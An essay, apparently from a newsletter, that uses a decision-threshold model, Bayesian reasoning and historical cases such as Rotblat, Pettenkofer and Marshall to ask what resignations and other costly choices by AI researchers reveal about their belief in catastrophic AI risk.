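Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a New York Times essay. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) presented both resignations as part of a wave of warnings. It also included two co-founders of the AI company xAI in that wave, but gave no reasons for their exits.

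Hitzig had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plans for advertising and worried that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. The charge is serious, and she was well placed to make it. But it concerns a business model, and someone who thought there was no chance of an AI catastrophe could have resigned for the same reason.

Sharma was vaguer about his reasons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur noted that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. In his letter, he described AI and biological weapons as part of a wider set of connected crises and said he hoped to study poetry. If that was his real alternative, he may have given up far more income than Leike did. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that he cared a great deal about something, but much less confident that it was the risk from AI.

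### Bengio's change of field

Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In 2023 he began to shift his research towards preventing AI from escaping human control, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems.

Bengio kept his university post, so he gave up little or no salary. But when a researcher changes subject in his late fifties, some of his expertise becomes less useful, and he loses time he could have spent on questions where he was a leading authority. He also risks losing the respect of colleagues who think the new concern is foolish. However, a famous scientist who warns about AI can attract donors and government attention. Bengio went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety and to raise about $30 million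 for LawZero.

These costs are harder to value in money than a block of shares, but a change of field can be informative in a way that a resignation is not, because the researcher has to keep choosing it. A resignation is a single decision, and a person who changes their mind a month later has usually lost the job already. Bengio has chosen his new subject again every year, although he could easily have returned to his old work, which colleagues already admired, if he had come to think the danger was small.

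### Costly choices by people who see less danger

Outsiders who count the choices of alarmed researchers as evidence should also count those of researchers who disagree. LeCun, who has long dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, left Meta at the end of 2025 after twelve years. He argues that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

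What LeCun gave up by leaving was modest by the standards applied to Sutskever. Meta had reorganized its AI work around a new team under a younger executive, which made staying less attractive, and LeCun's company raised about $1 billion within months. His departure is good evidence that he believes in his own approach, but only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because people who expect disaster soon mostly expect it from successors of the models he considers a dead end.

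The founders of Mechanize made a choice more directly related to AI risk. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that studies and forecasts AI progress, to start a company with the declared aim of automating all work. Some people in AI safety attacked the move, and the founders lost goodwill in a community where they were well known. But they also had investors and a chance of becoming rich, which could attract people with almost any view of the risk.

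Like the hydrologist's move away from the dam, their choice is still evidence of what they believed, even if they gave up little by making it. A forecaster who thought that faster automation would probably kill everyone would have found that choice hard to make. It suggests that three people who had studied AI progress closely did not expect disaster from speeding it up.

A sceptic about the AI business can also leave and keep his shares. In July 2026 another article in Fortune (2026) described Ho, a former OpenAI researcher whose own company was one day old. He argued that AI laboratories capture only a fraction of the value their models create. He kept his vested OpenAI equity, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth, though he could not yet sell it. Leaving cost him the future pay he gave up, less whatever he could expect from his start-up, which was already attracting heavy interest.

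### The cases compared

Among these researchers, only Kokotajlo clearly combined a stated fear of catastrophe with a large expected loss relative to his wealth.

| Researcher | What they gave up | Outside option | Stated reason | Was it a claim about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A part-time post at Google | Retirement at 75 | To speak freely about the dangers of AI | Yes |
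| Kokotajlo | His OpenAI job; he also risked about $1.7 million in vested equity, which he kept | Work at safety nonprofits | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near human-level AI | Yes, though he refused the exit terms to protect his freedom to criticize |
| Leike | A senior post at OpenAI | Similar work at Anthropic | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Partly; it concerned one company's conduct |
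| Sutskever | A weakened position at OpenAI | Founding his own company | Gave no complaint about safety | No |
| Aschenbrenner | Nothing by choice when OpenAI fired him; reportedly refused equity afterwards | Writing, then investing | None, since he did not resign | No |
| Sharma | A senior post at Anthropic | Studying poetry | The difficulty of acting on one's values in a world in peril | Unclear |
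| Hitzig | Her OpenAI job | Research and writing | Advertising and the manipulation of users | No |
| Bengio | Time and an established line of research | Safety research from the same university post | AI might escape human control | Yes |
| LeCun | A senior post at Meta | A well-funded company of his own | Language models are the wrong route to human-level AI | No |
| Mechanize's founders | Jobs at Epoch AI and some goodwill | A start-up with investors | The benefits of automating work | No; the choice suggests that they see less danger |

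## What belief a departure reveals

Fear of lung disease is enough to explain why a worker leaves an asbestos plant, because leaving reduces the worker's exposure to the dust. A researcher's fear that AI will kill everyone may be real, but it can't by itself explain a resignation from an AI company, because leaving offers no protection from a catastrophe that would kill former employees as surely as current ones.

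A researcher who fears the risk needs a further motive to leave. They may refuse to take part in dangerous work, whether or not the refusal makes anyone safer. They may have stopped trusting the managers, as Kokotajlo had at OpenAI. Or they may expect to do more good outside, as Hinton did when he left Google to speak freely. A researcher with a strong motive of this kind may resign over a mild worry, while a frightened colleague without one may stay.

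### A threshold for leaving

Let p be the probability a researcher gives to the work ending in catastrophe unless somebody changes its course. Leaving costs the researcher s, the pay they would forgo. Two other quantities matter only if the danger is real. One is c, the weight the researcher puts on having taken part. The other is i, the good they expect to do by staying, perhaps by making the systems safer. If the researcher measures all three in the same units, staying is worth s + p(i − c) more than leaving, so they leave if

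p(c − i) > s

If s is 1 and c is 10, a researcher who expects to do little good by staying (i = 2) leaves when p is above 12.5%. With i = 9, the threshold is 100%, so the researcher stays however likely the catastrophe seems. With i = 12, the researcher never leaves, and a higher p strengthens the reason to stay.

The person who leaves may therefore be less worried than the person who stays. A researcher with c = 20 and i = 2 has a threshold of 1/18, or about 5.6%, and resigns over a risk of 6%. A colleague with c = 10 and i = 9 stays even at a risk of 90%. Someone who feels no guilt about the work (c = 0) may still leave if they could do more good elsewhere, which makes i negative. At i = −10, their threshold is 10%.

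The asbestos worker's decision depends instead on the harm to themselves that they avoid by leaving. If that harm is 20 in the same units, and the worker ignores everyone else, they leave once p is above 5%. Most people value their lungs highly, so outsiders can guess this worker's threshold fairly well. Outsiders know much less about how a particular AI researcher weighs complicity or rates their own influence.

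### Similar fears, opposite acts

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, news came that Paul Christiano was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano put the risk of a permanent loss of control over AI, in which most people could die, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

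With s = 1 and c = 10, someone who puts the risk at 15% leaves if i is below about 3.3 and stays if it is higher. Christiano had grounds to claim a higher i than a pretraining researcher could. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. A commenter on his statement quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets this committee halt the release of a model. Another warned that the company could ignore its own governance.

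Christiano said that he held no OpenAI equity, but joining had other drawbacks. One critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways", and left an AI safety group that Christiano had influenced. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to gain influence inside powerful institutions. They were arguing about how much good an insider can do and what moral compromises that requires, which gives an outsider little reason to doubt that Christiano is worried.

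He and Coxon may not be equally worried, since Coxon's "strong chance" of everyone dying could mean far more than 15%. But an outsider who saw only that one man left an AI company and the other joined one might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about whether the danger was serious.

Economists have studied what observers can learn from people's choices without knowing their preferences. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) modelled people who choose in turn, each of whom has some private evidence and sees what earlier people did. Unlike earlier models of this kind, theirs allowed people to have different preferences. Each person takes an action when their belief passes a threshold that depends on their preferences.

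Lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's paper illustrate the difficulty with drivers in Texas, 70% of whom are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas. Nobody is sure which of two roads leads to which city. If the drivers became confident, the road to Houston would be busier. But at some intermediate level of confidence, the share of drivers on each road is the same whichever road leads to Houston, so nobody learns anything from the traffic. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning, and they proved that it can happen only if some types of people have opposed preferences.

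Some AI researchers leave when they are afraid and others stay because they are afraid, so the two groups have opposed preferences of this sort. Suppose a company employs 500 people who would refuse dangerous work and 500 who came to prevent a disaster. If the risk is low, 20 of the refusers leave in a year, along with 60 of the others, because they find little to do. If the risk is high, 60 refusers and 20 of the others leave. Because 80 people leave either way, an outsider who only counts departures learns nothing about the risk. If the outsider knows which group a particular leaver belonged to, the likelihood ratio in favour of high risk is 3 for a refuser and 1/3 for someone who came to prevent a disaster.

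People who joined a company to prevent a disaster also leave because they've lost hope of preventing it. In the model, i has fallen, although p may be the same. Outsiders learn mainly about the company's managers from such a departure. Bad management can make a catastrophe more likely, but someone who resigns over it may not have learned anything new about the technology.

### Rotblat and the purpose of the bomb

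The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, at the end of 1944. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in the journal Science, called him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in making a bomb.

Rotblat had not changed his mind about the physics. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) reports that in 1939 he told James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the project, that a uranium bomb was feasible. He joined to deter Hitler. Miller (2005) quotes him explaining that the Allies needed the bomb only to make sure that Germany did not use one.

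His doubts grew in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed on unhappily because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he recalled in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home.

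In the model, i collapsed. Staying had been worth a great deal while it might prevent a Nazi victory, and once that purpose was gone, nothing offset his part in making the weapon. He left because of what he had learned about Germany, so anyone who took his exit as a sign that the bomb wouldn't work, or that the physicists had found some new danger in it, would have been mistaken.

Outsiders could not have discovered this at the time. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes how the intelligence chief at Los Alamos confronted Chadwick with a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. The accusation proved unfounded, but the chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat (1985) made his reasons public only 40 years later, in *Leaving the bomb project*.

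Historians have since questioned that account too. Brown, his biographer, considers the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his story. The cover story may also have been partly true, because his wife wrote her last letter to him in December 1939 and he did not learn until 1945 that she was dead. Outsiders know the motive for even one of the best-known resignations in science mainly from what Rotblat wrote decades later.

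Rotblat also made a sacrifice later that involved no forecast. After Hiroshima he decided to leave academic nuclear physics for medical physics, because he wanted to choose for himself how others would apply his work. Chadwick told him that he was close to being elected a fellow of the Royal Society but never would be if he took a post at a London medical college. He took the post, and the society elected him only when he was 86.

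*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes two ways scientists can respond when others might misuse their research. They can work out how people are likely to use it and decide whether to go on, or they can change their circumstances so that the problem no longer arises. Rotblat's move into medicine was closer to the second. A scientist can make such a change without estimating how likely misuse is, so outsiders can't infer an estimate from the move.

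### "If they believed it, they would quit"

Some outsiders draw a conclusion from the researchers who stay. Coxon raised the question himself in his resignation thread, which Financial Express (2026) reproduced in part: if people at these companies truly believe that AI could kill everyone, "why are they still building it?" When people ask this as an argument, its steps are roughly these:

1. The researchers say that their work has a serious chance of killing everyone.
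2. Anyone who believed that would stop doing it.
3. The researchers have not stopped.
4. Therefore they do not believe it.
5. Therefore outsiders need not worry.

Many researchers say AI might kill everyone, and Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, argues from history that they mean it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was publishing papers by 2008 about superintelligent AI destroying human life. People who said this when AI was far from such power had no company valuation to inflate. Goedecke himself finds the catastrophe too silly to believe, so he isn't a partisan. But he uses "AI researcher" loosely for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, and a movement's long record doesn't prove that a particular employee who joined last year is sincere.

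The argument mostly depends on its claim that a believer would stop. In the threshold model, that is true only if p(c − i) exceeds s, and researchers who defend staying usually argue that i is large. They say somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful builder had better get there first. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons companies carry on. Goedecke adds that some researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all rival projects, so coming second would be worthless. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves from other AI, but warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

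The argument for joining the race is coherent, but it depends on a difference in risk that nobody can measure. Suppose a company's researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a careless rival wins and 15% if they win. They then have a reason to race despite the risk from their own success. But if their taking part makes everyone hurry and so raises the risk by six points, it is 21% even when they win, and they would have done better to stay out. Coxon made this kind of objection when he called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that would require extraordinary confidence that no better path was available.

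Even if the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, adding one more pretraining researcher there does not necessarily make it safer. Someone working on alignment can claim a more direct safety benefit, though they too may help the company move faster.

Critics also answer that the reply is convenient because it recommends the course that pays best, and their suspicion is reasonable. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the company's shares lose value, but he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader of the post on LessWrong asked why he would take equity at all, when his own judgement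 might one day count against releasing a model.

Convenience mostly casts doubt on what researchers believe about the good they do in their jobs. Someone who wants to keep a well-paid job can justify it by exaggerating that good or by deciding that the work isn't dangerous. A researcher who stays and keeps saying the work is dangerous hasn't chosen the more comfortable belief about its risk.

A person who builds AI only because rivals do should welcome a rule that binds the rivals. In July 2026, leading figures at the main AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and 1,386 employees had signed by September, according to Financial Express. They wrote that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field. People whose real reason for staying was the race would be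 expected to sign. But signing requires little sacrifice, and the statement asked for the option to slow down, not for a halt.

Some believers stay without any good reason. Rotblat later learned why other physicists, whose main motive had also been the threat from Germany, had remained at Los Alamos. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In their case s was too high. They shared the belief that led Rotblat to leave, and an observer who denied this would have been wrong.

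The last step, inferring safety from the researchers' disbelief, is also weak. If the researchers didn't believe their own warnings, outsiders would have one less reason for concern, but this would be a reason for confidence only if the researchers' private view was likely to be correct.

### When inconsistency is evidence

Logic textbooks class the complaint that a speaker doesn't follow their own advice as a fallacy, called tu quoque, Latin for "you too". A father who smokes can still be right that smoking is bad for his son. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argues that such complaints are still often relevant. They may suggest that the speaker is insincere or incompetent, or that nobody could follow the advice in practice.

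He says a speaker's failure to follow their own advice counts against their sincerity only if it meets three conditions. The failure must occur in circumstances like those the advice was meant for. It must happen regularly, since eating ribs once doesn't prove that a vegetarian is insincere. And it must happen close in time to the advice, because people change their minds.

AI researchers who warn of catastrophe and go to work every day meet the conditions of habit and time. Whether the circumstances match depends on what they recommend. Researchers who say nobody should work for AI companies act against their own advice by working for one, but those who say all the companies should slow down together do not, because one person's resignation would not bring that about.

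Aikin compares such cases to a train robbery. If all the passengers rushed the armed robber, they could overpower him, but one who tried it alone would be shot. A passenger who urges everyone to act together is not a hypocrite for staying seated. The analogy understates the AI researcher's responsibility, though, because the passenger only fails to resist, while the researcher contributes to the AI race. A closer match would be a passenger who carries the robber's bag because someone rougher would otherwise carry it.

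Hypocrisy can support the speaker's case. A father who hates smoking but can't stop is a good example of addiction. Aikin calls this way of turning the charge around "tu quoque judo". Similarly, developers who fear the race but feel unable to leave it are some evidence that its pressures are strong, though this doesn't make them evidence that superintelligence would kill anyone.

A listener can often judge a speaker's reasons without considering the speaker's conduct. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, takes the traditional view that a tu quoque reply is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. But outsiders to a technical field can't judge the reasons well. Aikin notes that bad arguments easily pass for good ones among people who don't know a subject, so signs of insincerity are fair grounds for suspecting that a speaker has cherry-picked the evidence.

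How much an expert's conduct should make outsiders doubt their sincerity depends on how many sincere people would have acted the same way. Suppose an outsider is 75% sure that a researcher who warns of catastrophe is sincere. If 90% of sincere researchers would stay in the job, and 99% of insincere ones would, learning that this one has stayed lowers the figure only to 73%. Now suppose that the manager of an asbestos plant calls the dust deadly but works in it every day without the free mask by the door. If 5% of people who believed the warning would do that, and 60% of those who didn't, an outsider who was 75% sure of the manager's sincerity should now be only 20% sure. The manager's conduct is strong evidence because the mask is easy to wear and protects the wearer, whereas an AI researcher has no comparable protection to refuse.

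An outsider can also condemn researchers' work without doubting that they believe it is dangerous. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport took the employees at their word and was appalled that people would build what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction. If he is right, the researchers should stop, but his complaint gives no reason to think they are insincere.

### Belief as what a person would stake

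The idea that conduct reveals belief better than words do has a precise form in the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In "Truth and Probability" (1926) he proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far they would act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could confirm it. The distance the traveller would walk to ask measures their doubt. If the right destination is worth r, the wrong one w, and the longest walk they would accept costs f, their degree of belief in the road is

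1 − f / (r − w)

If the right destination is worth 10 more to a traveller than the wrong one, and they would put up with a walk that leaves them 2 worse off, they are 80% confident. We can calculate this only if we know how much the traveller cares about arriving. The same is true of resignations. A researcher who gives up 1 unit of pay reveals a p above 2.5% if c − i is 40, but above 80% if it is 1.25.

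Ramsey knew that simple bets are an imperfect measure of belief. People value extra money less as they grow richer, some enjoy gambling or dislike it, and the offer of a bet can change a person's opinion. He proposed observing many choices by the same person, using some of them to work out how much the person values different outcomes, and only then inferring their beliefs. When someone resigns, outsiders usually see a single choice and can only estimate what the person gave up. A bet on human extinction would be even harder to interpret, because nobody could collect the winnings.

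In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued that belief can't simply be a readiness to bet or any pattern of preferences. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences about what happens in it. He may well be confident in those opinions, but none of his choices would reveal how confident he is. They concluded that degree of belief is a basic concept, which theories of choice use but can't define in other terms.

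If they are right, a researcher's failure to resign can be evidence of what the researcher believes but can't settle the question. Few researchers are like the monk, though, and a belief that would change none of their choices, however little they had to give up to act on it, would be hard to distinguish from mere words. Outsiders can therefore ask those who stay what would make them leave. One commenter called Christiano's decision defensible partly because he trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the board proved useless. If a researcher names such a condition in advance and stays after it is met, outsiders have much better grounds for doubting the researcher's sincerity than if they knew only that the researcher had stayed.

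## Sincere belief and true belief

An expert is sincere if they believe what their act or statement expresses, and competent if their beliefs on the question tend to be true. A sacrifice is direct evidence only of sincerity. Even if outsiders knew that Coxon believed every word of his resignation thread, they would still need to know how often beliefs like his are true.

### The limit on what an act can show

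In the earlier example, experts become worried with probability 0.6 if R is true and 0.3 if it is false, so even a perfect sign of worry has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If 5% of the worried experts leave in a year, along with 1% of the others, the probability that a given expert leaves is

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.034 if R is true

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.022 if R is false

A departure therefore has a ratio of 0.034/0.022, or about 1.5. If only worried experts left, the ratio would be 0.03/0.015, or 2, which is the upper limit. An expert who leaves is either worried, which favours R with a ratio of 2, or unworried, which counts against R with a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Because departures can include both kinds of expert, the ratio for a departure must lie between 0.57 and 2.

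For an outsider who starts at 5%, the ordinary departure raises the probability of R to about 7.5%. Proof of sincerity would raise it to 9.5%, so disputes over whether a particular researcher was sincere concern a difference of about two percentage points.

The limit holds if the truth of R affects departures only through the experts' beliefs. Under this condition, an expert with a given belief is just as likely to leave whether the belief is true or false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved a parallel result. If a follower is just as likely to adopt a leader's opinion when it is false as when it is true, the follower's agreement adds no support to that opinion, whether the follower agrees 80% of the time or 40%. Similarly, if outsiders were already certain that Hubinger believes what he wrote about extinction, his resignation would give them no further reason to think he is right.

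Leaving can be stronger evidence than worry in general if the experts who leave have better grounds than the worried experts who stay. Suppose 20% of experts would see an alarming test result if R is true, and 5% would see one by mistake if R is false. If only these experts leave, a departure has a likelihood ratio of 4. The extra strength comes from the test result, so an outsider needs some reason to think one exists, and Coxon says he revealed no secrets. The experts who leave may also have worse judgement than their colleagues. If only easily alarmed experts leave, and they make up 10% of experts when R is true and 8% when it is false, the ratio falls to 1.25.

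### Martyrs as witnesses

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's willingness to die for a claim is evidence that it is true. Blaise Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* (1670) that he believed only those histories whose witnesses would let their throats be cut. Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, that martyrs' deaths prove nothing about the truth of their cause.

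The two men had different kinds of claim in mind. Pascal was writing about witnesses to events. Someone who reports what they saw yesterday in good light is seldom mistaken, so a listener mainly worries that they are lying. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a witness is lying, that everything a liar says is false, and that honest witnesses are right 98% of the time. The report then has a 78% chance of being true, and proof of honesty raises that to 98%. But if honest believers in a certain kind of doctrine are right only half the time, the same proof raises the chance that their claim is true from 40% to 50%.

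Around the year 112 Pliny the Younger, a Roman governor in what is now northern Turkey, tried people accused of being Christians. He asked them three times whether they were, executed those who persisted, and released those who worshipped the Roman gods and cursed Christ. The condemned could have saved themselves, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. But they lived some eighty years after the events their religion was based on and knew of them only from others. Their deaths are therefore strong evidence of what Christians in the province believed, but only weak evidence of what had happened in Judaea.

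In his thread, Coxon gives an eyewitness account of colleagues talking about their fears, but he also forecasts a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed.

### How laypeople can judge competence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by qualified people (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

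Laypeople can rarely check the technical premises of an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman thought this a fair, though inconclusive, sign of greater knowledge. He trusted speed and polish less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Agreement from other experts helps only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be easy to check. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

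A sacrifice makes it less likely that an expert is issuing a warning for money, but it doesn't improve the expert's arguments, credentials or past forecasts, or make other experts agree. It is also only limited evidence against bias. Goldman observed that interests can distort what people honestly believe, and that a bias shared by an entire discipline is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

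The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust, using global warming as her example. Her criteria were expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus. She ranked laypeople lowest in expertise, then scientists in other fields, with active researchers and leaders in the field at the top. Conflicts of interest and a history of misrepresenting opponents count against an expert's honesty. Avoiding peer review, ignoring refutations and telling the press about findings before telling colleagues count against their responsibility. She concluded that laypeople should accept a consensus among trustworthy experts and suspend judgement if there is none.

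Some of this is harder than Anderson suggests, since schools don't teach people to spot fabricated data or survey a technical literature. Applying it to human extinction caused by AI is harder still. Climate science has doctorates, journals and decades of results, but nobody has an established record of forecasting extinctions caused by machines, so nobody qualifies for the top of her ranking. She would advise suspending judgement. That is sensible for someone deciding what to assert, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI companies has to rely on some estimate of the risk, even if they choose to do nothing.

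Public resignations also don't fit Anderson's standard of responsibility well, because they often reach the press before anyone has reviewed the claims in them. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. But Anderson meant her standard for research findings, and Coxon announced none. The standard would count more heavily against someone who resigned over a new experimental result and gave it to a newspaper while refusing to show colleagues the data.

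### Which claims a model-builder can judge

A forecast of extinction combines several claims, and Delangue's joke about the air-conditioning technician fits some of them better than others.

| Claim | How well a pretraining researcher can judge it |
|---|---|
| New models are improving quickly | Well, since this is their daily work |
| The company tests and guards its models poorly | Partly, since they may see only their own team's practice |
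| AI will soon do most AI research | Partly, since it also depends on how organizations work |
| More capable systems would escape human control | Somewhat, though alignment researchers study this directly |
| Such a system could kill everyone | Little, since it depends on biology, weapons and infrastructure |
| Governments would fail to stop it | Little, since it depends on politics |

Suppose an outsider puts the chance that AI takes over most AI research within five years at 30%, the chance that people then lose control at 20%, and the chance that everyone dies as a result at 25%. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5%. If a pretraining researcher's testimony doubles the first figure to 60%, the total rises to 3%. Even complete certainty about the first step would raise it only to 5%. Any further increase has to come from evidence about the other two steps.

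Lambert makes a similar distinction. He thinks Coxon acted genuinely and that many laboratory employees share his views. He grants that the researchers who bet on AI early were right "again and again" about what it would be able to do, but argues that this doesn't make their next forecast right. They expect AI that works on improving itself to bring explosive progress, and he thinks they underestimate how much human decisions and resource allocation will slow it. He also expects the models to remain weak at intuition and creativity for longer.

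A reader replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a serious loss of control without any such explosion. The reply weakens part of Lambert's argument, since people might lose control of AI even if progress is gradual, but it doesn't show that the loss would be fatal. Lambert also has a stake in the debate, because he supports freely available models and expects severe restrictions on them if somebody uses one in a deliberate attack. By Goldman's test, an outsider should note this, just as they would note that Huang sells chips.

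When experts speak outside their competence, outsiders should stay close to their own earlier estimate of the risk, whether the experts are alarmed or sceptical. That estimate may itself be worrying.

### Two doctors who drank bacteria

In some past cases, later events showed whether a sincere expert was right. The cases below were chosen because they are instructive, so they can't be used to estimate how often sincere experts are right. That would take systematic data.

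On 7 October 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, the founder of scientific hygiene, drank a pure culture of cholera bacteria in Munich. Cabinet's *Ingestion / The X Factor* explains that he wanted to show that germs alone do not cause disease. Cholera had killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg over the previous two months, according to Mendelsohn. Robert Koch, who had identified the bacterium, held that it caused the disease. Pettenkofer looked for the cause in the soil, and a medical journal's 1886 *Abstracts from Foreign Exchanges* had called him a "bitter enemy" of Koch's theory. After drinking the culture, Pettenkofer had a bout of diarrhoea and recovered.

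He was 73 and had risked his life, but his survival was poor evidence for his theory. That December, Koch's pupil Friedrich Löffler said that if more professors had tried the experiment, some would probably have become gravely ill or died (quoted in Stricker). Investigators had also found the bacterium in healthy people, according to *Robert Koch*, so some people who swallowed it would stay well even if it was dangerous.

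Invented figures make Löffler's objection precise. Suppose that, if Koch was right, the drink would cause severe cholera in 20% of people, mild illness in 40% and no symptoms in the rest. If Pettenkofer was right, it would cause no severe cholera in Munich, and 10% of people would have a mild illness by coincidence. Escaping severe cholera is then only 1.25 times as probable on Pettenkofer's theory as on Koch's (1/0.8). If ten professors had drunk it and all escaped, that result would have been about 9 times as probable on Pettenkofer's theory. But Pettenkofer had diarrhoea, and a mild illness is four times as probable on Koch's theory. A 1900 textbook, quoted in Paget's *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904), took the self-experiments in Munich and Paris as proof that the bacterium does cause cholera-like disease. Koch was right about the cause, although Pettenkofer was right that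 exposure isn't always enough.

The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* reports that in July 1984 Barry Marshall, a doctor in Fremantle, Australia, swallowed beef broth containing bacteria scraped from two petri dishes. He and the pathologist Robin Warren believed that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused stomach inflammation and ulcers. They had already studied 100 patients to see whether the bacterium occurred in normal stomachs and whether its presence matched the type and severity of the inflammation, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

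Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. So did Morris, another investigator who performed the same experiment, and researchers recovered the bacteria from the inflamed tissue (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013, *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*). Neither experiment showed that the bacterium causes ulcers. That evidence came from later trials, in which antibiotics cured ulcers and kept them from returning. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

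An outsider who saw only the two men drink would have had equally good evidence that each was sincere. Judging by credentials, the outsider would have trusted Pettenkofer, an eminent professor, over Marshall, a junior doctor. Marshall later thought his inexperience had helped ("If the dogma is incorrect, it's better to know nothing about it"), but that advice is useful only to someone who already knows the dogma is incorrect.

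The result vindicated Marshall. A healthy person seldom develops gastritis within days of drinking broth. If this would happen to 80% of people on Marshall's theory and 2% otherwise, his illness favoured the theory by a factor of 40. Pettenkofer mostly predicted that little would happen, which was fairly likely on either theory. Neither calculation depends on the men's courage. Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Helicobacter pylori* that Marshall gave an ethical reason for being his own subject, saying that nobody else in the world could have given informed consent to the risk.

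A resignation shows what the expert believes about a danger but produces no new observation of it. Drinking a substance to test its effects also shows what the drinker believes, but the illness or recovery that follows is new evidence about the substance.

### Engineers who resigned

On 2 February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California. They told a committee of Congress that defects in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants made an accident certain, and that only its time and place were in doubt. Bridenbaugh had led a review of the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The review found that its designers had neglected some of the forces steam would exert on the structure.

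The three men had relevant skills and inside knowledge, but they were not independent witnesses. They resigned together during the campaign for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, and all three had ties to a spiritual group whose members were campaigning for it. The measure failed that June.

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. A 1975 government study had estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so by that estimate the chance of a meltdown by 1979 was about 2.5%. The accident was good evidence that the official figure was too low, as the engineers had believed. But a different company had built the reactor, its containment held, and little radiation escaped,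 so the accident did not support Bridenbaugh's particular concern.

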